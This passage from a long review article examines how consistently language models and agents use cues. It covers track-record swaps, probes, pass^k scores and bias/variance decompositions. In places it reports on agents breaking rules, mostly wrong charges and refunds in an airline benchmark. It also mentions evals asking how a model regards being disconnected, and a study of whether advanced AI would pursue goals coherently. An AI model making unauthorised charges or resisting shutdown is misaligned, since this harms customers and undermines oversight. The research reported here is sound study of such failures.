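The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a separate session, which location the evidence supported better. Then they swapped the two track records, left everything else alone and asked again. If a model always sides with the source that has the better record, the swap changes its choices by 100 percentage points. If the record has no influence, the effect is zero. These are results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

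| Model | Recognized the better source (%) | Effect of the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

As the Qwen models increased in size from 4 billion (4B) to 27 billion (27B) parameters, recognition rose from 19% to 99%, while the effect of the swap stayed below 10 points. This rise is overstated because only 46% of the 4B model's replies were in a valid format, and the researchers counted the rest as failures to recognize the source. But the 9B and 27B models always replied in the right format, and recognition still improved between them while the effect of the swap stayed below 1 point.

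Failed recognition can't explain this, because the effect was still 0.7 points in scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both before and after the swap. The models were also not choosing at random, which could also have produced an average effect of zero. In a rerun of 7,520 requests, only 0.4% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 1.4% of the 9B model's changed, though some consistency was expected because the researchers had switched off sampling for these models. Qwen3.8-27B made the same choice before and after the swap in all 300 scenarios.

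However, the 99% figure may overstate recognition. When both sources had equally good records, Qwen3.5-27B never said so, although that was one of the options. GPT-5.4 recognized only 4% of ties when both sources had been right seven times, and 83% when both had been right four times. Among the models with published results on ties, Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol recognized nearly all of them and also had the largest swap effects. A model that can pick the better of two records may still understand them less well than a model that uses them.

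GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.4, made full use of a cue that GPT-5.4 almost ignored, so this neglect can disappear in newer models. But all three successive versions of the 27B Qwen model had effects of 4 points or less. We can't attribute the difference between the Qwen models and the others to size, because the Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran on their providers' default settings.

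GPT-5.4 did respond to some evidence. Its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate original records or a shared one, while GPT-6 Sol's shifted by less than 1 point in the same test. Because the models used different cues, a ranking based on track records alone would be misleading. Qwen3.5-27B also favoured whichever report came last in the text by 44 points, although the order should not matter. An analyst who left text order out of the cues could mistake this consistent preference for inconsistency.

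Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the truth open in these choices, so none had a correct answer and an effect of 100 points is not a perfect score. Preferring a source that was right seven times out of eight seems sensible, but nobody can say how large the swap's effect should be. The experiment measures the judge's side of the lens. Neglecting track records would lower G only where they help predict the truth, as they usually do. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, all but the two smallest models were right at least 96% of the time.

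### Getting a model to use the cue

Zhang and colleagues then tried to increase the track records' influence on three Qwen models without giving the models new evidence. They inserted extra text just before the final question and ran all 500 scenarios with each version. The table gives the effect of the swap in percentage points.

| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
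| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts as a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The structured record and advice on weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The advice told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It did not favour either answer. It had a much bigger effect on the two larger models than restating the facts did. This suggests that they could compare two track records but didn't treat the comparison as a reason to prefer one report. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the models something about how to judge. Restating the facts also made a difference, although it gave no such guidance.

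The 9B model ignored the track records throughout. It did follow the advice about whether two reports had separate origins, and its response to that factor rose from 36 to 58 points. In Qwen3.5-27B, the advice reduced the influence of when events had happened from 82 to 71 points. A lender that instructs its agent to pay more attention to missed payments should therefore remeasure all the weights, because the instruction may also change how much the agent relies on income and debt.

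### Stating the right strategy and acting otherwise

An earlier experiment used a task in which the right action was known. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B play a game with several buttons, each with an unknown average payout. A good player has to balance pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying the others. One standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

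The researchers told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model calculated the correct button 87% of the time. Yet even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Much of the failure was a systematic preference for familiar buttons. Some of it may have been erratic, but the researchers did not repeat identical decisions to check.

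Larger models were less likely to copy repeated choices, but they still explored too little. When a history contained many repetitions of one button, the 2B model nearly always pressed that button again, regardless of its rewards, while the 27B model rarely did. But in games with ten buttons, the 9B and 27B models both tried only about 65% of the buttons in 50 turns. When the researchers made the 27B model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as UCB.

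Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that led to high payouts. This raised the share of buttons the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points, and adding a reward for untried buttons raised the share from about 50% to 70%. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that such gaps may arise because language models are bad at acting randomly, even when they know how likely each action should be. That doesn't explain this result, because UCB involves no random choice, but it could matter in games where a predictable player loses.

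Newer models have a similar problem in a more realistic task. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, showed up only through noisy signs like longer waits for a berth. Each week, the model placed an order and explained what it thought was happening. The researchers scored its costs against those of two programs, one that ignored the warning signs (a score of 0) and one that used them to calculate the probability of each problem (a score of 1).

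Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The two models with negative scores named the problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Deb and Krishnan think these models spent more on protection than it saved. A loan agent could make the same kind of mistake by recognizing a missed payment but giving it far too much weight.

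*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their final decisions on cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision did not follow it. Mentioning a step is weak evidence that the model knows it is right, because in some of these cases the model listed several acceptable treatments and then asked for more information. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, simply committed to a treatment more readily, often to the wrong one.

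### A second lens inside the model

A model's written output is only one way to learn what it has picked up. Laubrock separates how a model encodes cues from how it turns them into an answer, and treats these stages as two lenses in series. A judgment can go wrong at either stage. For example, a loan agent might fail to register a missed payment, or register it and then treat it as a good sign.

Measuring the first stage requires a *linear probe*. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, usually thousands. A probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights on texts whose authors they know, then test the probe on other texts. It works much like the lender's regression for default, with the network's internal numbers as the cues.

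Laubrock scores probes and answers on the same scale, *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures how well a judge separates two classes. When one AI-written and one human-written text are picked at random, d′ is 0 if the AI text gets the higher "AI" score half of the time, 1 if it does so 76% of the time, and 2 if it does so 92% of the time. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get the higher score. The measure does not depend on the judge's threshold for answering "AI", so a model that calls every text human can still have a high d′ if it gives AI texts a slightly higher probability of being AI.

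Six base models and the assistants their developers made from them judged three sets of German texts. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. With the same plain prompt, the d′ of the six assistants' answers ranged from −1.01 to 0.68. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average and lowered it in 14 of 18 comparisons.

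The negative values point to a wrong rule, because random variation can move d′ towards zero but not reliably below it. In the chat messages, most of the assistants treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages were less formal than the students'. This reversed weighting explains the negative G that Laubrock found for the two Gemma 3 models.

A pilot with commercial models suggests that size helps. Laubrock asked the models to judge whether an AI wrote each chat message and to rate their confidence. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked an AI message above a human one only 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 69% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had written some of the messages. None of the four models in the pilot labeled more than 16% of the messages as AI, so the larger models' confidence ratings contained useful information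 that hardly showed in their yes/no answers.

Post-training had the opposite effect on a different task, in which the models had to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, for a d′ of 4.54, the highest value the test could give. The d′ of the models' answers was only 0.80 for the OLMo 2 base model and −0.88 for the Apertus base model. In both models, a probe fitted to statements without a "not" sorted the negated ones the wrong way round, as if it registered only whether the city and the country belonged together. This may partly explain the poor answers. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the first stage of post-training, the d′ of the answers rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus.

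Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of these two models and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 added labelled judgments of who had written a news article. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

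| Texts judged | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The probe results hardly changed, so the training mostly affected how the model used information it already had. The training also made the model's judgments of chat messages worse than chance, because the features that indicate AI writing in news articles indicate human writing in chats. A lender could cause the same problem by training an agent on car loans and then using it for mortgages, if a sign of high risk in car loans is a sign of low risk in mortgages. The study doesn't show that the original post-training harmed the model's judgments in the same way, since fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations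 alone did not reproduce the harm.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Many researchers object that a probe may find information that plays no part in the model's answer. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label. One safeguard is to test how well the probe learns random labels. When Laubrock shuffled the authorship labels, the probes fell to chance. But a simple classifier that counted words (d′ = 1.73) did better on the chat messages than most of the probes, so the probes may have detected ordinary differences in vocabulary that the model never connected with authorship.

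In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much of what a probe reads affects behaviour. They took a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B and split the model's internal state into thousands of separate features. Only about one in eight of the features the probe relied on most were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap reversed up to 27% of the model's true/false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

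*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained a probe to predict which animal a model was about to name. It then replaced the internal states the probe read with states from a prompt that led to another animal. If the model had been using the information the probe detected, this swap should have made it name the other animal. The results suggested that the information had little effect on the model's answer.

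The objection also applies to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), which fitted two probes to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One detected whether the model needed a tool, such as a calculator, to answer a question, and the other detected whether it would call one. Near the output, the two probes read almost unrelated directions in the network's internal state. This suggests that larger models also fail to connect needing a tool with calling one, but probes alone cannot show that the model ever treated the signal of need as a reason to make the call.

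Laubrock responds by changing the internal states and observing the effect on the answers, which requires no probe. *Activation patching* copies the states from one version of a model into another version while the second processes the same prompt. For the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. When Laubrock copied the base model's states for the words of the summary into the fine-tuned version halfway through the network, the fine-tuned version's answers hardly changed. Copying the states for the question that followed the summary instead raised its d′ to 0.41. At that depth, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question.

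The same exchange worked for the negated statements. Giving the base models the fine-tuned versions' states for the words after the statement raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, matching the fine-tuned versions.

This answers only part of the objection. By the middle of the network, the states for the later words already contain information from the text, so the exchange shows where a difference ended up but not where it began. In the earlier layers, the fine-tuned OLMo 2's states for the negated statement itself accounted for up to 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented negation as well as how it used the result. The experiments also covered only a few small models.

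The training study gives more direct evidence that a model can start to use information that a probe has detected in it. Laubrock fitted a probe for news authorship to the OLMo 2 base model, before any fine-tuning, and applied it to the chat messages. The model's answers to those messages correlated with the probe's scores at 0.68 after training with correct news labels, but only at 0.04 after training with random labels.

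For agents that reason before they act, changing the written reasoning has so far worked better than editing internal states. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself to be, and its past choices to estimate which squares it valued. After the model had reasoned, the probes located it less accurately, but its actions fitted these estimates better. Pushing the model's internal state towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a push in a random direction. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that said the model's second choice was correct switched the action in 62.5% of cases even when the model had been at least 95% sure of its first choice.

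## Repeated runs: does consistency keep pace with accuracy?

The tasks in most agent benchmarks share no cues, but researchers can still run each task several times and count the successes. They have done this for dozens of models, including some of the newest, so repeated runs provide the broadest evidence on whether agents become more consistent as they become more accurate.

### Three scores for repeated runs

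Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is *pass@k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *pass^k*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. A benchmark reports each score as an average over its tasks. Researchers don't know the true p, so they estimate the scores from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs on a task, for example, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 33%.

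*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a third score, called outcome consistency, which is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a yes/no result, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracting that from 1.

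Two agents can both be 90% accurate but differ in consistency. Agent A always solves the same 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B solves each task on 90% of its runs.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Agent A gets full marks for consistency even though it fails a tenth of the tasks, because it fails the same ones every time.

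### Why the consistency score depends on accuracy

Above 50% accuracy, the lowest possible score for outcome consistency rises with accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. They concede that a perfectly accurate agent must also be perfectly consistent, but argue that this matters only in the limit. An agent like B, with the same p on every task, has the lowest score possible for its accuracy. It scores 0 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.7, 0.64 when p is 0.9 and 0.81 when p is 0.95.

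The score can be converted into repeatability, the correlation r between one run and the next. Here each run counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the correlation is taken across tasks. If a is the agent's accuracy,

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × a × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

For agent A, r is 1, but for agent B it is 0, because B's failures in one run don't help predict which tasks it will fail in the next. B's score of 0.64 therefore reflects only its accuracy.

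For a given repeatability r, the formula gives the same outcome consistency at 20% accuracy as at 80%. Suppose r stays at 0.60 while accuracy rises from 20% to 50% and then to 80% across a series of models. Outcome consistency falls from 0.74 to 0.60, then returns to 0.74. It is the same for the first and last models, which correctly reflects their equal repeatability. But if accuracy rose from 50% to 90% and outcome consistency stayed at 0.70, r would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.17. When outcome consistency doesn't change, repeatability may have held steady or fallen sharply, and only the accuracy figures can show which.

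### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, counting GPT-5.2 twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. They took 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the τ-bench benchmark, where simulated customers want to book, change or cancel flights. They excluded the other 24 because those tasks contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times.

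They then scored the models on four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What it covers | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, similar steps and similar costs | Outcome consistency is still low, with no dependable improvement across both benchmarks |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, reformatted data and reworded requests | Most models, old and new, cope well with failures and new formats; sensitivity to wording varies widely, with modest gains in the latest models |
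| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence fits its results | Confidence is closer to the true success rate; agents have become better at telling which tasks they failed on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how much harm this could do | The newest models break far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The overall reliability score is a poor test of whether consistency is keeping up with accuracy, even though the claim that it isn't is based on this result. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is an average of three parts, so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total. Another two ninths come from the two robustness measures that had little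 room to rise because they were already close to their maximum.

The separate results for outcome consistency are better evidence, but they also have weaknesses. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which turns off random sampling. Users can't set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these ran with their default sampling. Only one of the five models from 2024 was a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten later ones, so a larger share of the newer models had this extra source of variation.

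The samples were also small. With 26 tasks, one task going from five successes to four lowers the average by 0.025. Five runs per task make agents look steadier than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.20 instead of 0, and agent B would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

### Are smaller models more consistent?

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Their paper and Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, both attribute this to larger models knowing more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs.

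That may be true, but low accuracy can produce the same pattern. With r at 0.60, a small model that solves 20% of the tasks has an outcome consistency of 0.74, while a larger one that solves half of them has 0.60. The small model scores higher because it fails most tasks every time. Elsewhere in their data, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones, and they think this is probably because the models kept failing the hardest ones. Converting each model's score into r would help separate the two explanations.

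The other parts of the consistency score do not depend on success in this way, but a low score on them is not always a fault. One part compares the kinds of action an agent takes in different runs, and another compares their order. Agents mostly chose similar actions but took them in different orders. A loan agent that reads the bank statement before the credit file in some runs and after it in others would score low on order, even if its rating never changed. Varied steps make an agent harder to audit, but they can help it get around an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest that users who value such flexibility leave this part out. Varying costs are more clearly a problem for anyone with a budget, and on GAIA the amount of computing the agents used varied considerably from run to run.

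Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public leaderboard for this work, also covers 15 agents. The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out on 19 May 2026, so evidence on later models has to come from other benchmarks.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One task is to count the mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details but require the same skill. People answered 91% of the originals correctly, typically in about a minute.

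Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers, since an agent that was right 99% of the time, independently on every try, would get 16 in a row only 85% of the time.

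Kelly and colleagues subtract family pass^4 from family pass@4, the chance of at least one correct answer in the same 16 tries. This gap ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It narrows as single-try accuracy rises, and ranking the models by either measure gives the same order except for two swapped pairs of neighbours.

But the gap measures more than inconsistency. A model that always failed one question in each family and always solved the other three would have a gap of 100 points, even though its results would be the same in every run. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from questions it answered correctly in only some runs.

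The scores for single questions separate these cases better. Dividing pass^4 by pass@1 gives the chance that a success will be followed by three more on the same question. Dividing 1 − pass@4 by 1 − pass@1 gives the chance that a failure will be followed by three more failures. This table applies both calculations to successive versions of several models, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Success followed by three more | Failure followed by three more |
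|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2 | 91.5 | 81.9 | 94 | 66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 97.8 | 93.7 | 98 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 98 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 76.8 | 94 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 96 | 66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 94 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 98 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 90.9 | 75.8 | 90 | 56 |
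| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 94 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 98 | 63 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 95 |

In every line of models, successes became more dependable as accuracy rose. The chance that a failure would repeat three more times, shown in the last column, had no such trend. It was between 52% and 71% for all 18 models except GPT-6.2 Astra, whether the model failed on 3% of tries or 31%. Steady and erratic failures have therefore declined at roughly the same rate, so consistency has kept pace with accuracy on these questions.

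GPT-6.2 Astra resembles agent A. Its accuracy was 97.8%, which would have given a family pass^4 of about 70% if its errors had been spread randomly across all the questions. Its actual family pass^4 was 92.4% because nearly all of its errors were on about a dozen questions that it failed every time. A few mistakes in the answer key could account for a large share of these failures.

When Kelly and colleagues set the same model to low reasoning effort, its pass@4 was still 97.9%, but its pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 90.7%. Reasoning for longer hardly changed which questions the model could answer. It mainly made the model's correct answers more consistent. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, more effort also raised pass@4, from 86.4% to 94.5%.

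Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had failed at least once, so these questions are not a representative sample of easy ones. This filter put the panel's members, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a disadvantage, so the table omits them. Most of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers finished writing the questions.

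The variants also show that some apparent inconsistency is a steady response to a detail in the question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on only one of the four questions. Different models tended to fail the same question, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the pattern. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed runs. In lens model terms, the models responded similarly to a changed cue in that question.

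### Everyday tasks for agents

Agents that have to take many steps are less consistent. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records or checking a freight bill for duplicate charges. Each task came with a folder of realistic files, some of them out of date. The models ran in five *harnesses*, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions, and at three levels of reasoning effort. They attempted each task three times in each harness at each level of effort. One pairing of model and harness was left out, which made 84,600 attempts in total between 7 November and 2 December 2026. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement for correctness and safety.

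On average, 42.9% of attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. In about a third of cases, the same model with the same settings passed on some attempts and failed on others.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 62.5%, and was also more repeatable than the average. It passed at least once in 75.1% of cases and all three times in 48.8%, which leaves 26.3% with mixed results. These figures imply that two of its attempts at the same task had the same result about 82% of the time, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.65 and an r of 0.63. The same calculation for all the models together gives 0.55 for both. Accuracy explains little of the difference in outcome consistency. With r fixed at 0.55, raising the pass rate from 42.9% to 62.5% would increase outcome consistency by only 0.02.

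The more accurate agent was not always the more consistent one, though. GPT-6.2 Astra passed fewer attempts than GPT-6.1 Sol (58.8% against 61.4%) but passed all three attempts at a case slightly more often (46.7% against 45.8%). The harness also affected the results. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0% of attempts in the Claude Code harness and 61.0% in the Pi harness, but it passed all three in 44.7% of cases in Claude Code and 48.3% in Pi. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but a lender that picked the harness with the higher pass rate might get the less repeatable agent.

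A stable overall score can hide a lot of this variation. In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate was 59.6%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across the three rounds of attempts. But it passed all three attempts in only 48.3% of cases. Some tasks changed from pass to fail between rounds and about as many changed from fail to pass, so the total barely moved. Getting the same score on two runs of a benchmark is therefore no evidence that an agent repeats its results on individual tasks.

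Part of the variation came from the grading. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, checking between 5 and 13 requirements for each. In a sample of 278 of these checks, it agreed with human graders 89.9% of the time. Because an attempt fails if it misses any requirement, a single grading mistake could give two equally good attempts different results. The agents were probably somewhat more consistent than these scores suggest.

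### Why these scores do not give G or R_s

All three scores record only whether a run succeeded. G depends on how an agent weights the cues, which a count of successes doesn't show.

The lender's steady agent, for example, applies a poor rule the same way every time. If the lender turned the agent's ratings into yes/no predictions of default, its outcome consistency would be 1, although its G is only 0.71. The erratic agent, whose G is about 1, would have lower outcome consistency. On pass^k, both agents would lose marks, the steady one for its rule and the erratic one for its random variation, but the score would not separate these causes. Both would also lose marks for unpredictable defaults, which the lens model counts under R_e.

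A high pass@k is not a measure of knowledge either. An agent that predicted defaults by tossing a coin would be right at least once in four tries for 94% of applicants. The score is more informative for tasks that are nearly impossible to solve by guessing, such as writing a long program that works. Even then, an agent with a high score can reach a correct answer but may not be able to recognize it among the wrong ones.

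These scores are closer to R_s, the product of linearity and the square root of repeatability, but they reflect only the repeatability term, and only roughly. The match is good for yes/no decisions, because an agent's success on a case changes between runs exactly when its decision changes. An outcome consistency of 0.64 then means that two runs reach the same decision 82% of the time. On other tasks, success can vary between runs even when judgment doesn't. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the agents' judgment was almost perfectly repeatable, but their success was not. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Most of the others failed solely because they did not name all the files behind the choice.

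An agent that gives a different wrong answer on every run still gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because every run fails. To separate a steady bias from random variance, researchers have to compare the wrong answers and see whether they resemble one another.

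## Bias and variance in the errors of larger models

Suppose the right rating for an applicant is 50, and the lender's erratic agent gives 35 on Monday and 55 on Tuesday. The squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. The agent's average rating is 45, which is 5 points too low, so the steady part of this error is 5², or 25. Each rating lies 10 points from the agent's average, so variation accounts for the other 100, which is 10².

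They always add up in this way. If M is the agent's average rating over many runs, then

mean squared error = (M − right answer)² + variance between runs

The first term is the *squared bias*. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. Here it is 100 / 125, or 80%. An agent that always gave this applicant 39 would have almost the same squared error (121), but its error-incoherence would be zero. To score a whole set of questions, researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so the questions with the largest errors count most.

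Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether more capable models will fail by reliably doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time.

### A loose match with the lens model

Bias is similar but not identical to poor matching, and the same is true of variance and poor repeatability. Suppose an agent's ratings have a variance of 100 between runs, its average ratings have a variance of 400 between applicants, and its only consistent error is rating every applicant 10 points too high. Its repeatability is 400 / 500, or 0.80, and its error-incoherence is 50%. If the lender subtracts 10 from every rating, error-incoherence rises to 100%, but repeatability stays at 0.80 and G doesn't change.

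Randomness in outcomes can also look like bias. Suppose each applicant has a 20% risk of default and an agent always rates them 20. No agent could do better, but if a default counts as 100 and a repayment as 0, the mean squared error is 0.2 × 80² + 0.8 × 20² = 1,600. None of this error comes from variation between runs, so a decomposition into only bias and variance would count it all as bias. The full decomposition has a third term for such noise, which Hägele and colleagues assume is zero. That is reasonable for exam questions with an answer key but would be wrong for loans.

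### What the researchers tested

The idea came from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later one of the paper's authors. Humans are intelligent but often undermine their own plans, whereas many people who worry about AI assume that a superintelligent system would pursue its goals very consistently. In a small survey, four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings reflect the impressions of 11 people, so Hägele and colleagues measured errors directly.

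| Task | What the model does | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Probability given to wrong options |
| SWE-bench | Repairs faults in real software | Share of the software's tests that fail |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about its own behaviour, such as how it regards being disconnected | Departure from the safe answer |
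| Synthetic task | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface | Distance from that point |

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and added Gemma 3 and Llama 3 to study the effect of model size. They collected at least 30 answers to each question, except in the synthetic task.

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from three runs with each of ten sets of example questions placed before the real one. Some of the variance is therefore a response to changed input, which is not poor repeatability in the lens model. The commercial models also gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter. A model that always gave each of four options 25% would have no variance, so all of its error would count as bias, even though it favoured no wrong answer.

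### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every task and for every commercial model tested. On GPQA, the relationship between the two was almost the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones were more accurate. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the runs on each question at their median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, though accuracy was similar in both halves. The same was true on SWE-bench when they divided the runs by the number of actions.

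This comparison rules out differences between questions as the cause, but the actual cause is still uncertain. Small mistakes may build up over many steps. Or a long argument may be able to support several answers to a question where a short one could support only one or two, in which case the pattern reflects the question more than the model. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A lender therefore has little reason to cut its agent's reasoning short, but it could treat an unusually long run as a sign that another run might give a different answer.

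### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models made smaller errors in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate across the groups, while variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. As a result, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. For Llama 3, error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

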